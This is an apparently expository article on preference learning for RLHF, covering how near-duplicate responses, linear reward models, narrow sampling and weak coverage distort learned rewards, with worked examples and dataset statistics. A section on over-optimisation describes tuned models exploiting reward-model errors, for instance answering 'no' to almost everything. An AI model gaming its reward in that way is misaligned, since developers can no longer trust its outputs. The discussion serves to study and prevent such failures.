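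Without a penalty, the fitted reward of a is 0.12 higher than that of b before the copy of the third response is added, and 0.10 lower afterwards. With the tuning strength used earlier, τ = 0.1, tuning multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by about 3.3 in the first case and 0.37 in the second, a ninefold difference.

An actual copy isn't necessary. Showing c more often has the same effect. Suppose c makes up a share w of the opponents, and a and b share the rest equally. Against an opponent that is equally likely to be a or b, a wins about 57% of the time and b about 43%, so a is ahead by 0.139. Against c, b is ahead by 0.189. The two average win rates are equal when

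0.139 × (1 - w) = 0.189 × w,

which gives w = 0.42. With three equally common alternatives, c's share is 33% and a leads. With the copy, c and its duplicate make up 50% of the opponents and b leads.

Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness, although it doesn't train a separate reward model. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), half the population gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally common as opponents, raising the third one's share of opponents from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second. The order is this sensitive because the first two responses are almost tied in direct comparisons, where the first is chosen about 49.8% of the time. Shirali and colleagues stress that more data doesn't help, because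 the order depends on the sampling even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

They also looked for the effect in survey data from the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for these answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and used them to calculate average win rates. When the opposing answers were sampled uniformly, the third answer had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving 20% of the sampling probability from some opposing answers to others changed the winner. The win rates come from a model of choice, because nobody in the survey compared pairs of answers, but the example shows that the reversal can occur with preferences estimated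 from real survey data.

Halpern and colleagues describe a common criticism of the Borda count, that it favours options many people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others reject. The third answer's success fits this criticism.

In RLHF, the responses that a given response is compared against usually come from the language model that developers are about to tune. Its reward therefore depends on how often people prefer it to what that model tends to write. If a new version of the model writes more responses like c, the learned reward can rank b above a, even with the same people and the same opinions.

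### What it means to be robust to near-copies

Collections of generated text contain few exact duplicates but many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to concentrate around a few answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. The number of wordings of each answer in the dataset depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses, and may have little to do with what people prefer.

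Voting theorists have studied this problem since Nicolaus Tideman introduced the independence of clones condition in 1987. It requires that adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change whether the winner is one of the near-identical candidates or someone else. The Borda count fails this condition. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward learning. There the condition has to cover every reward as well as the winner, because tuning uses all the rewards.

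They represent each response as a list of numbers, such as a language model's embedding of the text, and measure the distance between two responses as the ordinary distance between their lists. They also assume that, for every annotator, the rewards of two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of this distance, so responses that are close together have similar rewards.

A learning rule is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses M and every tolerance t > 0, there is a distance s > 0 such that adding a new response within s of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than t and gives the two responses rewards within t of each other. This definition assumes that the datasets before and after the addition are both representative.

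Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard regularised fit isn't robust in this sense, and the running example is the proof. The copy of c is at distance zero from the original, so it is within s however small s is. But adding it reverses the order of a and b, so at least one of their rewards must change by a fixed amount. The fit therefore fails the definition for any tolerance below that amount.

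Developers could merge exact copies of a response before fitting, but that doesn't solve the problem for near-copies. Any cut-off for merging those leaves some pairs just outside it, which the fit would treat as two separate opponents, while treating slightly more similar pairs as one response.

The failure also gives people a way to manipulate the reward. Anyone who wants b to beat a can add paraphrases of c, which b beats easily, without changing any annotator's mind. The same thing can happen by accident when developers add a new batch of responses to an old dataset. Procaccia and colleagues note that if the rule isn't robust, developers have to check each addition for near-duplicates of existing responses.

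### Weighting responses by the space around them

Their solution is to give each response a weight that depends on how much of the space of possible responses it represents. For each y in M, w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in M. The weighted fit minimises

-(sum over all x and y in M of w(x) × w(y) × p_D(x ≻ y) × ln σ(r(x) - r(y))) + (λ/2) × (sum over all x in M of w(x) × r(x)²),

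where λ is the strength of the penalty. Apart from the penalty, this is the same expression as before, but the weights now come from the geometry of the responses instead of the frequency with which developers drew them. The fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate against opponents weighted in this way.

A Voronoi diagram assigns every point in a space to its nearest representative. In an example from the paper, S is a square with sides of length 1 and M contains three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The table shows how adding a fourth response at (0.9,1), close to the corner (1,1), changes the weights.

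| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | none | 0.395 |

The new response takes nearly all of the nearby response's weight because it is closer to most of the region they share. Their combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420, whereas with equal weights for all responses their share would have risen from a third to a half. As the new response moves closer to the corner, its effect on the other two weights shrinks to zero.

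The proof that the weighted fit is robust follows the same reasoning. Adding a response at distance s from an existing one changes the weights of the others by an amount proportional to s, and introduces comparisons whose probabilities differ from the neighbour's by an amount proportional to s. The quantity to be minimised therefore changes by an amount of order s. The penalty makes this quantity curve upwards around its minimum at least as fast as a parabola, so the best rewards move by at most order √s. The near-copy has to be four times as close to halve the guaranteed limit on the change in rewards.

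Procaccia and colleagues also interpret the weighted fit as an approximation to the fit developers would get if they could include every response in S. The approximation uses the results of the nearest neighbour in the dataset for each missing response. If the responses in M are spread evenly, all the weights are equal and the weighted fit gives the same rewards as the standard one, once the penalty is scaled to match.

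Choosing the space is difficult because the embedding and the boundaries of S can decide the winner, just as the choice of queries did. In the running example, the weighted fit keeps a ahead of b when the three alternatives each represent a third of S, and adding an exact copy of c doesn't change this. But if responses like c occupied half of S, with a and b sharing the rest equally, the weighted fit would put b first even without the copy. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that the guarantee holds only relative to a fixed geometry. Developers still have to decide which differences between responses count as large, even though they no longer have to find duplicates.

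### A test with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits in a simulation with gpt-4o-mini, where descriptions of Paris that emphasised romance, art and food stood in for a, b and c. For a second dataset of 1,000 comparisons, they added "restaurants" to the list of topics as an approximate clone of food. This raised the share of food-related descriptions from about a third to about a half, above the 42% at which the theory predicts a reversal.

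They converted the descriptions to embeddings with another OpenAI model and trained neural networks to predict rewards from them. With the standard fit, the topic with the highest average reward was romance in the original dataset and art in the dataset with clones. With the weighted fit, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets.

This matches the theory, but the gaps are small for datasets of this size. If the simulated annotators had chosen exactly like the three-type population, romance would lead art by 0.030 in average win rate in the original dataset and trail by 0.025 in the other. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors of these gaps are about 0.027 and 0.031, so chance could produce a reversal or hide one. Procaccia and colleagues argue that their datasets are too large for random variation alone to explain the change, but repeating the experiment many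 times would test this better. It is more reassuring that the weighted fit stayed stable, because it used the same two datasets and random errors in the choices would have affected it too.

The simulation may also exaggerate how much of a problem clones are in practice. The researchers told the model which topic to emphasise, and they acknowledge that ordinary answers to "describe Paris" would probably mix the topics more. The experiment used only one prompt and no human annotators. It does not show how often near-copies change the rewards in real preference datasets.

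For the weighted fit, the researchers defined S as a cube in the high-dimensional embedding space, and they report similar results for other choices of S. But most points in such a cube don't correspond to any text that a language model would write, so it is unclear why a response should get more weight when many of these points lie closest to it.

### How many comparisons the ranking needs

The fit depends only on average win rates, so to find the ranking, developers need one accurate average for each response rather than an accurate proportion for every pair. Comparisons with many different opponents can all contribute to that average.

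Suppose there are 100 responses and uniform opponents. In each round, developers shuffle the responses, split them into 50 random pairs, and ask a new randomly chosen person about each pair. Every round gives each response one result against a random opponent. These results are independent from round to round, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. Allowing each of m responses an equal part of the total risk δ gives

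n ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) comparisons for each response.

With ε = δ = 0.05 and m = 100, this comes to 1,659 comparisons per response. Each comparison counts towards the averages of two responses, so the total is 100 × 1,659/2, or about 83,000. Matching every pair to the same accuracy takes about 12 million comparisons. This saving holds however much people disagree, because the calculation doesn't use a model of choice. The large saving in the previous section depended on everybody sharing one reward.

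The resulting dataset is far from representative. Each pair appears about 17 times, so if the population is evenly split on a pair, the observed proportion has a standard error of about 0.12. But the average win rates have a standard error of only about 0.012, because errors on different opponents mostly cancel.

Some errors cancel out. In the three-type population, suppose a dataset understates the share preferring a to b, the share preferring b to c and the share preferring c to a by ten percentage points each. Each alternative loses ten points against one opponent and gains ten against the other, so its average win rate against uniformly chosen opponents doesn't change. The fitted rewards are the same as those from a perfectly representative dataset, even though a majority in the inaccurate data prefers a to c.

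The more similar the responses are, the less of the ranking 83,000 comparisons can settle. If every estimated average is within 0.05 of its true value, two responses are certain to be in the right order only if their true averages are more than 0.10 apart. Suppose the 100 averages are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. Neighbours are then about 0.004 apart, so a typical error of 0.012 spans about three places in the ranking. The data would separate good responses from bad ones but might not identify the best. The running example has only three alternatives, but a and b are just 0.03 apart, so guaranteeing their order by this method takes about 16,000 comparisons.

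The accuracy also holds only for the mix of opponents that developers used. Suppose they later decide that one of the 100 responses should make up half of the opponents, perhaps because it represents a large region of S. Half of every average then depends on about 17 comparisons, and the average's standard error rises from about 0.012 to 0.06. Developers who know in advance which weights they want can avoid this by drawing opponents in those proportions.

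### When responses share the same weights

If everybody prefers x to y, and each person ranks the responses consistently, an unrestricted fit gives x the higher reward. This is because x does at least as well as y against every other response and wins their direct comparison, so its average win rate is higher. Social choice theorists call the requirement that a unanimously preferred option rank higher Pareto optimality, or unanimity, and nearly every standard voting rule satisfies it.

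That guarantee depends on the free scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, Bradley–Terry fitting can give a response that everyone prefers a lower reward than the alternative. The result covers a wide family of methods that penalise a reward model for disagreeing with people's choices, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another standard one doesn't remove the problem.

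Their proof uses three responses, here called g, h and k, and a near-copy of each. The table gives a numerical example of this construction with two features, where 60% of people have weights (1, 3) and 40% have weights (-1, 0). Everyone always picks the response they score higher, and annotators compare all 15 pairs equally often.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
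|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | (2, 1) | 5.00 | -2.0 | 0.53 |
| g′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.90 | -1.9 | 0.51 |
| h | (1, 1) | 4.00 | -1.0 | 0.31 |
| h′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.90 | -0.9 | 0.29 |
| k | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| k′ | (-0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | -0.02 |

Everybody prefers k′ to k, but the fitted weights are about (0.22, 0.09), which gives k′ a slightly lower score than k. Twelve of the 15 pairs compare responses from different groups, with large differences in features, and people split 60 to 40 on each of them. The best fit to these twelve pairs puts most of the weight on the first feature, where k′ is slightly worse than k. The unanimous pair has little influence on the fit because its two responses have nearly the same features, so even a large change in the weights would barely alter the predicted choice.

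Here too the outcome depends on the queries. The fit would put k′ first if annotators compared k′ with k more than about 2.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. With free scores, changing how often people compare two responses could never reverse a unanimous preference between them in this way.

### How often this should matter

Violations of unanimity probably do less damage than the theorem might suggest. Ge and colleagues prove that such a population exists but don't show how common it is. In the numerical case, the two responses differ very little, and so do their fitted rewards. With τ = 0.1, tuning would multiply the ratio of k's probability to that of k′ by only about 1.2. Halpern and colleagues add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. They consider the failure important mainly because it means ignoring the strongest possible agreement among annotators.

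The linear case is also a simplification, since developers usually train the features too, but the failure could still occur when they do. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer kinds of reward model.

Ge and colleagues also prove that fitting a linear reward can produce a ranking that contradicts the majority on some pairs, even when another linear reward would match the majority on every pair. Earlier work had found that fits with free scores can contradict majorities too, but Ge and colleagues say that result relied heavily on comparing some pairs more often than others. Their own result holds when annotators compare every pair equally often.

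Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation of why RLHF works well despite results like these. They start from the usual practice of collecting one label per pair, which makes a response's average win rate the share of its comparisons that it won. If one response beats all the others in such a dataset, it has the most wins and gets the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues show that the fitted reward then respects majorities, and that developers with several labels per pair can get the same result by replacing each pair's labels with their majority vote.

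This defence is weaker when people disagree, because one person's label can differ from the majority preference. Suppose 55% of people prefer response x to each of 99 others. One of those others, y, loses to x, but 90% of people prefer y to each of the remaining 98. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, x wins about 54 of its 99 comparisons on average, while y wins about 89. The fitted reward will almost certainly be higher for y, although a majority prefers x to every other response. This happens because each response's number of wins is again an estimate of its average win rate in the population.

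Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that learns a linear reward model only from the majority's choice in each pair must sometimes rank a response below one that everyone likes less. They construct a different rule that respects both unanimity and majorities by choosing only among linear rankings that never contradict a unanimous preference. This requires each annotator's full ranking, or at least enough comparisons to know where everyone agrees. Datasets with one label per pair don't provide that information.

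## What if the responses that matter were never shown?

A dataset can match the population exactly on every pair in M and still contain no information about a kind of response that nobody saw. Guarantees about learned rewards often rule this problem out by assumption. For example, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers an annotator's preferences if every pair of possible responses has some chance of being shown. But when developers draw the pairs from the language model, many responses are so unlikely to appear that no affordable dataset would contain them.

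Leaving responses out of the comparisons does harm if people would have liked a response that the model rarely writes, or if tuning leads the model to write responses that were rare in the data.

### When the options are too alike

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators can show which of those they like best, but not whether they would have preferred a religious one.

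To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, each with four responses. They hand-picked three machine-written responses, two to represent the opposite ends of a value dimension and one to represent a balanced position between them. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each participant picked a favourite response to each of 20 prompts from the set.

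About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. A choice scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 1 at the opposite end, and 0.5 for the balanced response. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices' scores.

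In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced position, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

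The 41% figure probably exaggerates how badly the models serve people, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. Participants picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States and between 35% and 53% of the time elsewhere. Leaving those choices out also means that each person's scores rest on few choices. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, a typical American would have about three for each. Picking at random among the three hand-selected responses would then produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some of the variation between people is chance. The models' scores look more alike because they average over many more prompts.

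The figures for sets of responses don't have this weakness, and they bear more directly on preference data. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from one model, on average across models the set contained a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

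If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional response, a 15% chance of at least one in four draws would mean that about 4% of single responses were traditional. About 8% of random pairs would then contain one traditional response and one other, and only those pairs could show which kind people prefer. Reaching a 60% chance of at least one traditional response would take 23 independent draws, or more if the chance differs between prompts.

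Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses by asking the model to write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a survival-oriented response rose to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction doesn't mention either value dimension, so the models can evidently write these responses but seldom do so by default.

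### What a tuned model learns from narrow choices

The researchers next tested whether the range of responses affects what a model can learn. They built three datasets from the same set of about 6,000 opening prompts in PRISM. The first had independent samples from a single model. The second had PRISM's original responses, which were sampled independently from 21 models. The third had negatively correlated samples from a single model.

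GPT-4o then chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, in place of human annotators. The researchers trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. They compared four methods:

- Prompt steering shows the model ten examples of preferred responses without changing its weights.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
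- Direct preference optimisation trains it on preferred and rejected pairs.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The table gives the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred the tuned model to the original, averaged over both models and all four values. A method with no effect would score 50%.

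| Method | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety. When all four responses express the same values, the judge's choice between them is arbitrary, so the labels contain little to learn from. Collecting more labels for the same responses wouldn't change this.

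The averages include some weak results. Prompt steering the smaller model towards survival values gave a win rate of 43% with negatively correlated samples and 49% with PRISM's responses, so the new method did not help in every case. The GRPO figures are harder to compare because the researchers often used a stronger penalty with the independently sampled datasets, which holds the tuned model closer to the original and its win rate closer to 50%. But the gap remains where the penalties were equal. When the researchers trained the smaller model towards traditional values, its win rate was 51% with independent samples from one model and 83% with negatively correlated ones.

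The same judge labelled the data and scored the results. It agreed with the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Using one judge is reasonable for testing whether a method can learn a given set of preferences, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the tuned models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence against independent sampling is stronger than their evidence for the alternative. One clear failure is enough to show that standard datasets miss important preferences, but the new method has succeeded on only two value dimensions and may not work for others.

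### A dataset built to offer more variety

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each comparison, a person picked the best of four responses. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the responses came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was Llama's default answer. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English.

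At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, enough to estimate roughly how much people disagree about a particular choice. With ten people, the observed share choosing a given response can have a standard error of up to 0.16.

Recruiting a balanced sample was difficult, even with a specific effort to do so. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, and people over 55 generally struggled with the software. The researchers identified a subset of 2,215 annotators that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education as well. Every annotator needed some English because the instructions were in English.

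Even when prompted for diversity, the model still determines which values to include. In the earlier test, 40% of the sets produced after prompting had no traditional response and 47% had no survival-oriented one. Prompting also changes how often each kind of response appears as an opponent, which can change the learned ranking when people disagree, as in the example with copies of c. Developers who add a missing kind of response must therefore also decide how often to offer it.

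### When tuning moves away from the data

Even if the comparisons cover the original model's output well, the tuned model may write something different. The concentrability coefficient measures how different. If μ(x) is the probability of response x in the data and π(x) is its probability under the tuned model, the coefficient is

C = the largest value of π(x)/μ(x) over all responses x.

The coefficient is infinite if the tuned model can write a response that the data could never contain. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), learning from a fixed dataset in general is guaranteed to give near-optimal results if and only if the coefficient for the best policy is finite. The number of samples that suffices grows in proportion to that coefficient.

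Moving from the data to the tuned model multiplies the weight on any response by at most the coefficient C, so the average squared error in the reward also grows by at most a factor of C.

Suppose a model's responses to some prompt are plain 90% of the time, helpful 9.9% of the time and odd 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 0.3 for helpful responses and 0 for the other two kinds. Only about two in 1,000 random comparisons include an odd response, and by chance the fitted reward for odd responses is 0.8. The fitted rewards for plain and helpful responses are correct.

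With τ = 0.1, tuning multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 20 and 2,981 before rescaling. The tuned model writes plain responses 15% of the time, helpful ones 34% and odd ones 51%. The coefficient is 0.508/0.001, or 508. The typical error in the reward (the square root of the average squared error) rises from 0.025 in the original data to 0.57 under the tuned model.

The next table shows what happens as developers weaken the penalty.

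| Penalty strength, τ | Share of odd responses | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.13 | 20% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | over 99% | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The fitted reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls back to almost nothing, which researchers call over-optimisation. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study of the problem by Gao and colleagues, and says the usual precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from the original.

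In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still warn that a tuned model can drift and exploit weaknesses in the reward, and they present the same penalty as the common remedy. Zhang and colleagues encountered over-optimisation in their GRPO experiments, where the scores came directly from the judge instead of a fitted reward model. With weak penalties, models trained on PRISM's short responses answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this by choosing a separate penalty for each combination of model, value and dataset.

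A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits good changes and adds no information about the rare responses. In the example, a correct reward with τ = 0.1 would have raised the true average to 0.21, well above the best result in the table.

### Why direct preference optimisation needs broader coverage

Direct preference optimisation uses only the recorded pairs, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of other responses. Suppose the original model writes x and y half the time each and never writes z, and people like x and y equally. The training objective depends on how the ratio of x's probability to y's changes, so a model that still writes each half the time fits the data perfectly, and so does one that writes each 5% of the time and z the other 90%.

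Song and colleagues prove that the problem persists under a more generous assumption. For each response x, the method implies a reward of τ × ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) plus a constant, where π₀ is the original model. They assume that this reward, including the constant, is accurate on the original model's responses apart from a small average error. In the example, with τ = 0.1, an error of just 0.01 allows the probabilities of x and y to fall from 0.50 to about 0.45 each, leaving almost 10% for z. Because the original model never writes z, the penalty that the method was meant to enforce becomes infinite.

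Two-stage RLHF avoids this because it repeatedly samples new responses from the model during tuning, scores them with the reward model, and calculates the penalty on them. If the model began to write z, the penalty would immediately count against it. Song and colleagues call such methods "online", although people don't label the new responses. Their advantage is that they keep the model close to the responses the data covers, but they provide no new information about what people think of z.

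Song and colleagues express the difference as two coverage conditions. Direct preference optimisation needs global coverage, which limits π(x)/π₀(x) for every possible model π, where π₀ is the original model. One possible π always writes the response that π₀ is least likely to write, so the limit must be at least the number of possible responses. For ten-word replies with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it is at least 10³⁰. A guarantee with such a large coefficient wouldn't be useful for any real dataset.

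Two-stage RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies to models within a certain distance of the original. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the tuned model's responses. If every fitted reward lies between -R and R, the tuned model's distance from the original is at most 2R/τ. Song and colleagues then prove that the tuned model falls short of the best achievable result by at most a constant times the local coefficient times the typical error in the reward.

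This guarantee can still be weak. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the largest possible ratio for the tuned model is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee also requires bounded rewards, because a model that gave some rare response an unlimited reward could still fail.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation with HyPO, a version of direct preference optimisation with an added penalty on newly sampled, unlabelled responses. When a model with 2.8 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, the penalty raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50%. Its divergence from the original model fell from 69 to 49. A smaller model showed a similar pattern. These results fit the theory, but two-stage RLHF with PPO still had a higher win rate, and the experiment didn't test whether people would like the responses missing from the data.

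Direct preference optimisation can also succeed with responses it has never seen, if the model's structure relates them correctly to the ones it has seen. Song and colleagues use three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which the original model writes equally often. Suppose annotators compare only the first two, and the second has a reward 0.1 higher. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the third must have a reward 0.1 higher than the second. With τ = 0.1, tuning lowers the shares of the first two from 33% each to 9% and 24%, and raises the third's to 67%. The preferred and rejected responses both become less common, as researchers have observed in practice. The result is good only if people value the third response as the features imply. A feature that no comparison varies can make this prediction wrong.

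### Collecting new labels as the model changes

People can also label new responses from the partly tuned model. In the earlier example, if half of a second batch came from the original model and half from the tuned one, about a quarter of the responses would be odd. The concentrability coefficient would fall from 508 to just under 2, and annotators would soon reveal that the odd responses aren't worth 0.8.

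Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when developers repeat this process. In their version, each round applies direct preference optimisation to a new batch of labelled responses from the current model. If the batches are large enough, each round brings the model closer to the ideal one, so the next batch covers the relevant responses better. Earlier analyses had treated coverage as fixed.

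Let C now be a related coefficient based on the features of the responses, and let ε be the error that developers will accept in the model's weights. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated rounds need a total number of comparisons proportional to C × ln(1/ε). Methods limited to the original model's responses need a number proportional to C/ε² in the worst case. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about twice as many comparisons with repeated rounds, but about 100 times as many with only the original model's responses.

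New rounds don't remove the initial sampling requirement, since C appears in both expressions. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any method starting from the original model needs roughly as many samples as that model's coverage coefficient to find the best responses. If the best kind of response appears once in 1,000 draws on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws won't include it. The weak GRPO results with independently sampled data are consistent with this difficulty. GRPO also generates new responses, but it can reinforce traditional ones only if the model sometimes produces them.

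Kim and colleagues' worst-case result for fixed data applies when all the responses come from the original model, so it does not show that a fixed dataset is always at a disadvantage. They also propose a way to select responses in advance so that the method needs only two rounds and no longer depends on C. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses *coverability*, the lowest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. For example, if developers knew that tuning would produce one of 20 models, they could draw responses equally from all 20, and the coefficient would be at most 20 whichever model resulted.

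Kim and colleagues' proofs assume that one Bradley–Terry reward describes all the preferences and that the new labels follow it exactly. In practice, an AI system often provides the new labels because it is faster and cheaper than human annotators. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgments can lead to overfitting. The labels also represent the population only as well as that annotator predicts people's choices, so a further round of labeling can improve coverage of the responses while making the dataset less representative of people.

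### When nearby responses can stand in for missing ones

Developers don't need to show people every wording of an answer if similar responses have similar rewards, as Procaccia and colleagues assume in their robustness results. The Lipschitz constant K limits how fast any annotator's reward can change with the distance between responses. If nobody compared response z, but people did compare a response x at distance d from it, every annotator's reward for z is within Kd of their reward for x.

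This also limits the error in the population's preferences, even when people disagree. The Bradley–Terry curve rises by at most 1/4 per unit of reward, so replacing x with z changes each person's probability of choosing that response over y by at most Kd/4, and the population average has the same limit. With K = 2 and d = 0.1, the missing response's reward is within 0.2 of its neighbour's, and its population preference probability is within 0.05 of its neighbour's. If both responses in a pair are missing and each has a neighbour at distance d, the limit on the change in probability doubles to Kd/2.

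In principle, developers could use the assumption to catch unreasonable rewards. Suppose the odd responses in the earlier example lie at distance 0.1 from plain responses, whose reward of 0 is well established. With K = 2, an odd response can't have a reward above 0.2, so the fitted value of 0.8 must be wrong. If developers capped it at 0.2 and tuned with τ = 0.1, the share of odd responses would fall from 51% to 0.3%, and the true average reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.21.

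The dataset can't establish K, because K has to hold everywhere, including among responses that nobody has compared. Changing a drug dose from 5 to 50 milligrams may barely move a text's embedding but turn good advice into dangerous advice. If that change lowers the reward by 3 over an embedding distance of 0.05, K must be at least 60. A neighbour at distance 0.1 then determines the missing reward only to within 6, which is too imprecise to be useful.

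Covering the whole space closely enough is also difficult because the number of responses needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If S is a square with sides of length 1, a regular grid of 64 responses puts every point within 0.1 of a response. For a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, a regular grid needs about a trillion, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more. Real responses fill only a small part of such a space, so covering them is easier, but developers would still need examples from each part that matters.

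Smoothness is therefore most useful for paraphrases and small variations. If the nearest compared response to a religious reply is a secular one at distance 1, then even with K = 2 the religious reply's reward could be up to 2 higher or lower than the secular one's. Someone evenly split between the secular reply and a third response could then have anywhere from a 12% to an 88% chance of choosing the religious reply over the third response.

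## How should a fixed labelling budget be spread?

Labels cost money, so developers have to decide which pairs to ask about and how many people to ask about each one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a series of open reward models, puts the cost of one labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the 12 million comparisons needed to match every pair among 100 responses would cost $1.2 million to $8.4 million for a single prompt. The 83,000 comparisons needed to estimate each response's average win rate would cost $8,300 to $58,000.

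The table shows how the developers of some public datasets spread their labels. The figures for the first three datasets come from Zhang and colleagues. Most of the others come from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025). Those researchers prepared the data for their experiments, so the original datasets can differ in size. The number of MultiPref annotators comes from *ResponseRank*.

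| Dataset | Pairs or comparisons | Annotators | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | – | 3 to 5, average 3.5 |
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 227 | 4 |
| Reddit TL;DR, part with repeated labels | 3,217 | – | average 7.6 |

Each comparison in Community Alignment is a choice among four responses instead of two. PRISM and HH-RLHF both have one label per pair, but only PRISM records who made each choice, so nobody can check how much HH-RLHF's 115 annotators disagreed.

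### One label each, or several?

Suppose developers can afford N labels. They draw N/k pairs at random and ask k different people about each. Let B be the variance of the population preference probability from one pair to another, and let W be the average of p*(1 - p*), the variance of a single choice within a pair. The variance of an average over pairs is then

(kB + W)/N.

Asking more people about each pair increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one label per pair gives the most precise average. Suppose a response has a 30% chance of beating half of its possible opponents and a 70% chance of beating the other half. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.21. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of its average win rate is 0.016 if each label covers a new opponent and 0.025 if ten people judge each pair. With ten labels per pair, it would take about 2,400 labels to bring the standard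 error down to 0.016. If the list of opponents is short enough to cover all of them equally, B no longer adds to the error, and repeated labels do not reduce precision.

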